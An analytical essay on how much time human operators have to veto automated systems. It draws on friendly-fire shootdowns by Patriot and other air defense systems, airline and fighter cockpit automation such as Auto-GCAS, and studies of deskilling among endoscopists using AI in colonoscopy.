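The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003 had far less time, reportedly under ten seconds. The software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile, so the crew believed they were the target. According to a British accident summary that Bode and Watts quote, the crew queried the aircraft's IFF, got no response, saw that the track met all the criteria for such a missile, and launched. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

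That wording suggests that someone approved the shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic", so the approval may have been little more than a formality. The rules allowed Patriot crews to fire in self-defense, and hardly anyone outside the battery could object. The Board says a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with a sometimes weak link to its battalion headquarters and little connection to anything else.

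The British inquiry listed several causes, including Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, the crew's firing doctrine and training, the battery's operation on its own, and the condition of the Tornado's IFF equipment. The Defense Science Board thought the IFF problem went well beyond one aircraft. It found that the coded system the coalition relied on had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.

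An Iranian crew reportedly faced a similar deadline on January 8, 2020, when it fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked two bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The crew was operating a Tor-M1, a short-range, vehicle-mounted missile system that isn't normally connected to the national radar network. According to the Revolutionary Guards' air defense commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the crew had been told several times that cruise missiles were on the way. The operator mistook the airliner for one of them and tried to get authorization from higher command, but the call didn't get through because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data and fired without authorization.

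Much of this account comes from the force that shot the airliner down, which had reason to make the decision look hard. Iranian officials had first called a missile strike "scientifically" impossible. The report of a failed call is fairly believable because it reflects badly on Iran's air defenses. But if the operator needed permission and couldn't get it, the safe choice was to hold fire, and Hajizadeh's account doesn't explain why the operator fired.

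It is unclear whether the Tor was in automatic mode. Bode and Watts think it probably wasn't, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software was unlikely to confuse them. If they are right, a person made an error that the machine would have avoided. The aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian air corridor all indicated that it was an airliner, and an operator can read those in a few seconds.

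In both cases the wrong label also made the decision seem urgent. An anti-radiation missile leaves a crew only seconds to decide, but a friendly Tornado or an airliner climbing away from Tehran is no threat, and the crews could have waited without harm. They could not have known this without already knowing that the label was wrong. Operators therefore believe they have the least time to veto an engagement in the cases where a veto is most needed.

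More time might have helped the Tor operator reach headquarters. How the Patriot lieutenant could have used it is less clear, since the IFF query had already failed and there were few people to ask. The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, was probably in an even worse position, because it apparently fired from a single Buk launch vehicle without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally go with it. Experts whom Bode and Watts cite think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. How much of the engagement was automatic is unknown.

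### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby to get a "second look" before any launch. About a week later, on April 2, 2003, this precaution contributed to the loss of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Hawley gives the sequence of events.

Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare in case they had to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as the launchers came off standby, the software fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near where the missile should have been and hit the F/A-18, which was close by. Three airmen died in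 the two shootdowns.

Standby worked as a veto that lasted until someone lifted it, and lifting it also approved firing at any target the software had already selected. The director seems to have thought that one more decision remained before a launch. A separate "approve" button would have provided that decision, and a display showing that a launch was pending probably would have too.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight, holding that there was enough evidence after the launch to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Patriot lets a crew abort an interceptor in flight, but the director first had to realize that the order had caused a launch, and then work out that the target didn't exist, before the interceptor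 arrived. Hawley doesn't report how many seconds the director had.

Hawley's two accounts differ slightly. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that the software had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his later, more detailed account, the Patriot fired at a missile that didn't exist. If the later account is right, no operator could have recognized the F/A-18 by studying the target's track, because the track wasn't the F/A-18's. At most, an alert operator could have noticed that the "missile" looked spurious.

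The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley considers this requirement impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask. Patriot units didn't fire again in that war, and luckily no more missiles came.

### Two friends in 11 engagements

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent.

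The software could have been extremely accurate at telling aircraft from missiles and still produced a rate like that, because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. According to the Defense Science Board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile (the Board rounds it to 4,000).

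Suppose that each friendly flight has the same small chance of leading to a mistaken engagement, which can be called the error rate. Then

share of engagements that are mistaken = (friendly flights × error rate) ÷ (friendly flights × error rate + missiles engaged)

Patriot and its crews mistakenly shot at two of 41,000 friendly flights, an error rate of one in 20,500. Even so, the formula gives 2 ÷ (2 + 9), which means that 18 percent of engagements were fratricide.

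The error rate is even lower if each battery's observation of an aircraft counts separately. The Board counts about 60 Patriot batteries and estimates that they had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. They could not all have observed every flight, because a Patriot radar covers only one sector and the batteries were spread over eight countries, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). If they had, there would have been 2.46 million chances to make a mistake, and two mistakes would be a rate of one in 1.2 million, so the actual rate was higher than that. The Board is still right that with so many friendly aircraft about, even a very unlikely failure will probably happen.

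Cutting the share of mistaken shots to 1 percent in the same war would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, 22 times better than Patriot's. A heavier attack would have lowered that share without any improvement in the error rate. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, two mistaken shots would have been 0.2 percent of the total.

This changes how useful a veto is. The imaginary operator who catches 80 percent of mistaken shots and wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound ones was right in fewer than one veto in ten when only one planned shot in 200 was a mistake. With two mistaken shots and nine sound ones against missiles, the same operator would on average stop 1.6 of the mistaken shots and 0.45 of the sound ones, so nearly four vetoes in five would be right. The operator's skill is the same in both cases, but mistakes make up a larger share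 of the planned shots in the second. Crews should therefore be quicker to object when there are many friendly aircraft around and few missiles, and slower in a massed missile attack. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that crews trained to trust largely automatic software would suit heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the conditions of 2003, and it recommended giving operators more control.

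Eleven engagements are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for two in 11 runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The formula also fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. If interference caused the false track, the number of such errors depends on how long the radars were running and how they interfered with each other, not directly on how many aircraft flew past. More friendly flights would still make an interceptor launched at a false track more likely to home in on a friendly aircraft.

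### The jets lost over Kuwait

Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

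Most people took this to mean missiles fired from the ground. Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) couldn't confirm the story but found it plausible, because everybody survived and the damage to one jet looked too light for most large ground-launched missiles. The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, since a fighter patrolling against drones is also part of a country's air defenses.

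If the newspaper is right, a pilot chose a target and fired, then did so twice more, and no console operator or automatic mode played a part in the loss. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) asks why the pilot didn't identify the jets first. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and if it fails, Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify the target by eye before shooting. The pilot presumably also knew that American jets were in the area. The pilot may have been expecting drones, but nobody has published the pilot's account or said how much time there was to decide.

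No final finding seems to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in September or later, still relies on CENTCOM's March statement for these three losses. On September 24, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that the available information did not fully explain why the jets were misidentified.

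In a similar loss on December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. The loss followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks, and CENTCOM has preliminarily attributed it to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It isn't yet clear whether anything hit the F-16.

### Who fired, and what they were missing

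| Case | Time reported | How the shot came about | What the crew thought it was | Who could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 4 min | The captain decided | An attacking F-14 | The captain, or an officer who checked the altitude |
| Tornado, 2003 | Under 10 s | The crew launched on the software's label | An anti-radiation missile | The lieutenant |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not reported | Automatic launch after launchers came off standby | A ballistic missile | The tactical director, before or after launch |
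| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | About 10 s | Probably an operator | A cruise missile | The operator, or a headquarters out of contact |
| F/A-18 (Gettysburg), 2024 | Almost 5 min without a cease-fire order after the alarm | The captain decided | A cruise missile | The captain, operators on the ship, the battle watch officer |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Not reported | Reportedly a fighter pilot | Not reported | The pilot |

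Only the F/A-18 in 2003 was clearly shot down by an automatic launch, and a person's order triggered that launch. Requiring human approval for every shot would not have saved the airliner in 1988 or the Super Hornet in 2024, because a human gave approval in both cases. It probably wouldn't have saved the Tornado or Flight 752 either. These cases weaken the argument for relying on approval as the main safeguard, but they don't show that automatic modes are safer, because nobody has published how many engagements crews carried out in each mode. Ten accidents in 10,000 approved shots, for example, would be a lower rate than one in 50 automatic shots.

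Human and machine error are also hard to separate. The Patriot lieutenant approved a shot at something the software had classified as a missile. Rogers acted on a wrong altitude that was probably connected to a reassigned number. Bode and Watts argue that official accounts cite "human error" too readily, which leaves the people at the bottom of the chain of command responsible for how others designed the system. Iran's response to Flight 752 fits their argument. Hajizadeh said, "If there was a mistake, it was made by one of our members." The Navy seems to have come closer to the truth when it blamed the Gettysburg's captain and also paid to repair the software.

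Having more time didn't reliably prevent a mistake. Most of these crews lacked a fact that somebody else already had or could easily have looked up. The display on the Vincennes showed the airliner climbing. People on the Truman's side of the radio knew that the "missiles" were jets. Air traffic controllers in Tehran could presumably have told the Tor crew which airliner had just taken off. A crew can ask for such information if it has four minutes, but if it has only ten seconds, the information must already be on the screen. Extra seconds for the operator are of limited use unless someone also fixes the data link.

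### The vetoes nobody recorded

All the cases so far ended with a missile hitting, or nearly hitting, the wrong aircraft, which is why there are reports about them. When an operator stops a mistaken shot, there may be no inquiry and no public record.

Accident reports can't show how well vetoes work, because they cover only the shots that operators failed to stop. Imagine two armies, each with software that plans 100 shots at friendly aircraft over several years. If operators stop 90 of them in the first army and none in the second, investigators will write ten reports on the first and 100 on the second. Every report will describe a human who failed to prevent a shootdown. Someone who read only the reports would conclude that human supervision never works in either army, although in the first it works nine times out of ten. The number of reports would help only a reader who also knew how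 many mistaken shots the software had planned.

Clear examples of a successful veto are very hard to find in public sources. The captain of the Sides was right not to fire on Flight 655, but his decision didn't stop a system that was about to fire. The third Super Hornet near the Gettysburg may have survived because someone objected or because of the order in which the crew dealt with its targets; which of these happened is unclear from the published accounts. The missile that missed the other jet is also a doubtful case. The Washington Times writes that it "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone aborted it. Marine Corps Times reports only that the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out, felt it pass behind them and watched it explode in the water.

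Patriot's record is similar. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, when the software got tracks wrong but no fratricide followed. Alert operators may have prevented fratricide in some of these cases and luck in the rest. A CENTCOM spokesperson quoted in Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* said that Patriot crews in 2003 also chose not to engage six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Those decisions were correct, but they relied on a computer's prediction of the impact point and did not require crews to question the target's identity. The standby order between the two shootdowns may have prevented other mistaken launches, but nobody seems to have counted them.

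Correct automatic shots are recorded more often, because armies like to announce them, but the announcements aren't very reliable. After the 1991 war, official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the figure below 9 percent. The evidence is stronger for 2003, when the Army claimed nine successes in nine engagements. The Defense Science Board found that enough other sensors had observed eight of them to call them successes, and judged the ninth a probable success.

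Wrongly holding fire does get recorded if people die, as they did on the Stark. The public record therefore contains disasters caused by wrongly firing and by wrongly holding fire, but very few cases that ended without disaster. It can show how a veto can fail, but not how often operators succeed.

Armies could find this out from their own logs if they recorded every aborted engagement and later checked what the target had been. Tests would be better, because the testers know in advance which tracks are real. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still appeared in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its plan and crews faced something they hadn't trained for. Testers could also count how many of those errors the crews caught.

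## How the time available compares with cockpits and clinics

Missile crews usually get far less time to question a machine than doctors do. But airline pilots train for some decisions that they must make in less time than the 14 seconds the warship's crew had to deal with a fast missile.

| Decision | Time | What the person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engine failure just before an airliner is too fast to stop | About 1 s | Brake or continue the takeoff |
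| Collision alert in an airliner | 5 s, or 2.5 s if the instruction changes | Climb or descend as instructed |
| Fighter about to hit the ground | About 5 s of warning | Pull up, or let the computer do it |
| Warship, missile at 850 m/s | 14 s | Approve or veto a shot |
| Warship, missile at 306 m/s | 61 s | Approve or veto a shot |
| Air France 447 | Under 1 min to prevent a stall, over 4 min in all | Work out what is wrong |
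| US Airways 1549 | About 3.5 min | Choose a place to land |
| Screening mammogram | 1–2 min | Decide whether anything looks suspicious |
| Patient who cannot breathe under anesthesia | 1–8 min | Open an airway |
| Colonoscopy | 9–10 min | Find growths in the bowel |

The warship figure is how long the crew has before a deadline, while the mammogram figure is how long radiologists usually take with no deadline.

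### Rehearsed seconds and unrehearsed minutes

Before each takeoff, an airliner's crew works out V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still come to rest on the runway. Many official reports call it the "decision speed". The Flight Safety Foundation objects to the term because the pilot must have already decided and taken the first action by V1. According to Code7700, a reference site for professional pilots, manufacturers have to leave an interval before V1 for the pilot to recognize an engine failure and react. That interval is usually about a second. American rules also add the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1, which is 144 meters at 140 knots. The extra runway helps a pilot who brakes slightly late, but two seconds is too short for deliberation.

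Pilots can decide this quickly because they have very little left to judge. If an engine fails below V1 they stop, and above it they normally take off on the remaining power. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* notes that stopping should work if the response is immediate and follows the set procedure. NLR (2010), the Dutch aerospace laboratory, found that pilots rarely try to stop above V1 but that doing so can cause a serious accident. A series of such accidents led the American authorities and the industry to study the problem in 1989 and publish training material on the decision in 1993. Few maneuvers now get as much attention as the rejected takeoff when pilots move up to jets, according to *Proficiency*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association.

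Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision may be 15 to 35 seconds away, the system instructs the pilots by voice and display to climb or descend, and they should start within 5 seconds. They may refuse if the maneuver looks unsafe, but otherwise they must comply, even if an air traffic controller tells them something different. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while their system was instructing them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

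Aviation has therefore dealt with its shortest deadlines mostly by discouraging independent judgment. An air defense operator has to disagree with the machine to catch a misclassified aircraft, so the rejected takeoff is poor evidence that the operator could do so in 14 seconds.

Pilots can also fail when they have minutes to respond, if the emergency doesn't match anything they have rehearsed. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft began to stall in less than a minute. The crew had more than three minutes left, but never lowered the nose long enough to recover. All 228 people aboard died.

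In January of the same year, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after takeoff from New York. About a minute later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson River. They landed there, and all 155 people aboard survived. The checklist for losing both engines assumed a much higher altitude, and the crew had no time to finish it. Investigators later tested turning back in a simulator. Some pilots who turned at once reached a runway, but the attempt failed when the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow realistic time to think.

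Sullenberger's crew and the Air France crew both had minutes, though Sullenberger's had slightly fewer. The biggest difference between them was probably how clear the problem was. The loss of both engines was obvious, while the Air France crew had to diagnose a stall just after their instruments had started giving conflicting readings. The crew of the Vincennes had about as long and also misunderstood what was happening.

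### The slower pace of medicine

Clinicians can usually stop and look again. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and searches for growths while slowly pulling it back. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a median withdrawal time of 9 minutes for experienced endoscopists and 10 minutes for less experienced ones. AI software marks suspicious spots on the video. A spot may be in view for only a few seconds, but the endoscopist can move the camera back to it without the delay causing harm.

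Radiologists are less rushed than their pace per image suggests. McDonald and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic calculated in 2015 that a radiologist there had to read an image every three or four seconds to get through the day's work. But a single scan can contain hundreds of images, and the radiologist can scroll back or ask a colleague.

The closest medical equivalent to a missile crew's deadline comes when a patient under anesthesia has stopped breathing and doctors can't get a breathing tube in. A healthy adult who breathed pure oxygen beforehand has about eight minutes before blood oxygen falls to a dangerous level. Without that preparation, it can take about one minute. The last resort is to cut an opening in the front of the neck, and the most common mistake is waiting too long to do it. In 2005, doctors in England spent about 20 minutes trying to get a tube into Elaine Bromiley, who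 had come in for routine sinus surgery. A nurse fetched the equipment for the neck incision and told them it was ready, but they kept trying with the tube, and Bromiley later died. As on the Gettysburg, people in the room recognized the problem but couldn't get the people in charge to act on it. British guidelines now limit the number of attempts before the doctor has to move on to the next method, so the doctor doesn't have to decide under pressure when to give up.

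### A machine that waits for the pilot

Fighter aircraft provide the closest parallel to a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. According to Air Force Magazine, 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths were caused by flying into the ground, often because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, compares the jet's path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot doesn't pull up in time, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

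The engineers had to decide how long the computer should wait before acting. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots dived toward the ground and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled out earlier or later than they meant to. Pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Auto-GCAS therefore acts with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too late for a person but enough for a computer. A pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would already have pulled up by then, so the pilot's inaction is good evidence that something is wrong.

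Two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other as the automatic recovery approaches. In test aircraft they appeared about 5 seconds before it. The pilot can pull harder than the computer, but interfering is risky. NLR quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that a wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. That is plausible, since a jet descending at 300 meters per second falls 90 meters (about 300 feet) in that time. The engineers blocked the pilot from rolling or turning during the recovery, but left a switch on the control stick that disengages the system completely.

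Before Auto-GCAS, the Air Force tried six systems that only warned the pilot, and the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots ignored or switched off the systems that warned too early. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed Auto-GCAS, counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by July 2020. One of those pilots was probably a student who lost consciousness in an F-16. According to Air Combat Command, the student's instructor watched the jet recover less than four seconds before it would have crashed. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel put the total at at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The U.S. Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets too (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Set To Install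 Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

Auto-GCAS is good evidence that a machine can act on its own at the last moment and still leave a person a usable override. It is much weaker evidence for automatic fire, because an unnecessary pull-up spoils an attack run, while an unnecessary missile launch can kill an aircrew. The designers of Auto-GCAS put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the ground third. A missile defense system with the same priorities would put sparing friendly aircraft ahead of stopping missiles, which few commanders would accept during an attack on a city.

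The fighter also loses less by waiting. A pull-up that just clears the ground works as well as an earlier one, whereas a ship that holds its interceptor until the last useful moment gives up its second shot. The F-16's computer has a map of the ground before takeoff, while a missile crew has to work out during the attack what it is looking at.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots keep the skills they need when automation fails. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation.

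The pilots flew fairly well by hand. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent on autopilot. They kept to their course almost as well as the autopilot did, although only two of the 16 said they ever practiced flying that way.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had once trained to do but none still practiced. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Six of the 16 flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

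The researchers then made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots noticed the problem, but 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust, and half the group set off the warning four or more times. The Air France crew had also lost reliable airspeed readings, and this test makes their confusion look less like an unusual personal failure.

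Pilots who reported more daydreaming during the session set off more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to do it themselves. They may be right, but people whose minds wander easily might do worse in an emergency without having lost any skill. The experiment found weak skills but could not measure a decline, because nobody tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft.

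Hand skills may be less durable than Casner's results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. In November 2026, an American safety committee for private and other non-airline flying made a similar point about autopilots, connecting declining hand-flying skills with fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh (2026), *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

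### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

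The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Several things besides lost skill could explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thought the heavier workload might have lowered detection and doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Detection rates also fell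 most at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high figures drift back toward normal.

The results on AI days add to the doubt. With the software running, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before they started using it. The difference might be chance, but if it is real, either the software did not help much or something else about the patients or clinics had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed the same.

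Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, offered a more favorable interpretation, "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as viewing the whole bowel. They recommended that endoscopists regularly work with the AI switched off. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

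Pedersen and colleagues' trial, published in June 2026, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced endoscopists, this rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent. Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

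The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be a temporary habit that disappears once the software is gone. Their confidence interval also includes a drop of up to about five points among the experienced endoscopists. A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, covered 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one center. It found no decline in performance in examinations without AI, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden one. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. The effect would be more worrying if it appeared again in a trial that kept the workload constant.

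### What carries over to air defense

| | Airline pilot | Endoscopist | Air defense supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per decision | Seconds to minutes | Can usually look again | Seconds to minutes |
| Real decisions | Routine ones on every flight, emergencies very rarely | Every working day | Rare, then perhaps dozens in a minute |
| Feedback | Usually immediate | Days for growths removed, perhaps years for those missed | Often late or unclear |
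| Manual skill beforehand | Yes | Yes, if trained before AI | Often none |
| Adversary | No | No | Yes |

An endoscopist has time to take a second look, and a missile crew often doesn't. Lack of time is also why airlines drill fixed responses and why the F-16's computer acts without the pilot's approval. The other four differences would remain even if air defense operators had ten minutes for each track.

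People need frequent practice to keep up a skill. In the three months after AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists averaged more than 70 colonoscopies each. American Patriot units had 11 engagements between them during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Doubling the time for each engagement would have given the operators a better chance in those 11, but it would not have given them more cases to learn from.

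More time during the attack doesn't improve feedback afterward either. An endoscopist can learn from a laboratory within days whether a growth was an adenoma, but an operator may never learn which of 50 drones would have hit something if they had got through. Endoscopists' feedback is imperfect too, since a growth they miss may come to light only years later or not at all. Operators still get less feedback, both on the drones they engage and on those they let pass.

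The deskilling studies mostly concern people who had first learned to do the job themselves. The 747 pilots had once navigated by radio beacons, and the Polish endoscopists had decades of practice before the software arrived. An operator who has only ever supervised Patriot has no comparable skill to lose, so studies of trainees may be more relevant. Pedersen and colleagues' less experienced group did no worse after giving up the AI than before they had it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six people. Both results are mildly encouraging for air defense, but these trainees still handled the camera and examined the bowel themselves, so they got more practice than a supervisor who watches software do everything.

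Cockpit methods are harder to copy in air defense because an enemy can study how a crew behaves and adapt the attack. The V1 rule keeps working because engine failures don't adapt to when pilots will brake. If operators always stopped a shot at anything that followed an airliner's route, attackers could send drones along that route. If operators then learned to ignore the pattern, the next airliner would be in more danger.

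## Whether supervising at this speed uses or builds skill

A strong chess player can find a good move in five seconds because years of play have taught the player what such positions usually lead to. A missile crew could draw on experience in the same way when deciding whether to veto, so a short window doesn't rule out skill. But the operator, like the chess player, would have to acquire that skill beforehand. An operator might therefore use skill in a veto even if years at the console did nothing to build it.

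### Recognizing a pattern instead of comparing options

Gary Klein, a research psychologist, interviewed fire commanders about how they made decisions and found that they rarely compared options. They recognized the kind of fire and knew what to do. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) applies Klein's model, called recognition-primed decision making, to Patriot crews. An expert notices cues, such as a track's speed and height, that match a familiar pattern, and the pattern brings to mind an action that worked before. The expert imagines carrying it out and, if nothing seems likely to go wrong, does it. If the expert foresees a problem, he or she considers the next action that comes to mind.

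Suppose Patriot labels a track as a cruise missile, but the track is at 3,000 meters and slowing as it nears an airfield. A novice has to check the altitude and speed against remembered limits. An operator who has watched hundreds of jets land may recognize a landing approach at once, and can start questioning the label a few seconds sooner.

Air defense officers seem to decide this way. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, studied what decisions officers make when handling air attacks on an Aegis cruiser, what cues they rely on and what mental strategies they use. Klein co-authored the group's journal article, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996).

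*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers assessing a situation handled 87 percent of the information by matching its features to past experience. For another 12 percent, they put together a story that would explain puzzling events. When they chose what to do, they recognized a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94 percent of the time and worked out a broader strategy from past experience the other 6 percent.

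These percentages describe how officers decided, not how often they were right. The crew of the Vincennes also matched features to a pattern when they mistook an approaching aircraft that didn't answer radio calls for an attacking fighter. The figures do suggest that an experienced officer's advantage comes mostly from reading the track, which a good veto also requires, because the rules largely settled what to do once officers had made sense of it.

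The 12 percent may matter more for a veto than the 87 percent, because an operator has to ask what else could produce such a track to catch a mislabeled aircraft. That takes longer than recognizing a familiar pattern, and an operator with five seconds probably won't have time for it.

### What the Navy learned after the Vincennes

The Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program because of the Vincennes disaster. In its early simulator tests, experienced officers periodically lost their grasp of the situation. According to Morrison and colleagues, they mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and connected past events with the wrong track. Some held on to their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later. The Vincennes crew had made very similar mistakes. Since the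 officers in the tests were experienced, inexperience can't explain all of these mistakes.

Morrison and colleagues then designed a display to reduce how much the officers had to remember. It showed where a track had been, the crew's planned responses to that kind of target, and the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. They tested it with eight expert teams, each built around a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf. Each team worked through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display and two without.

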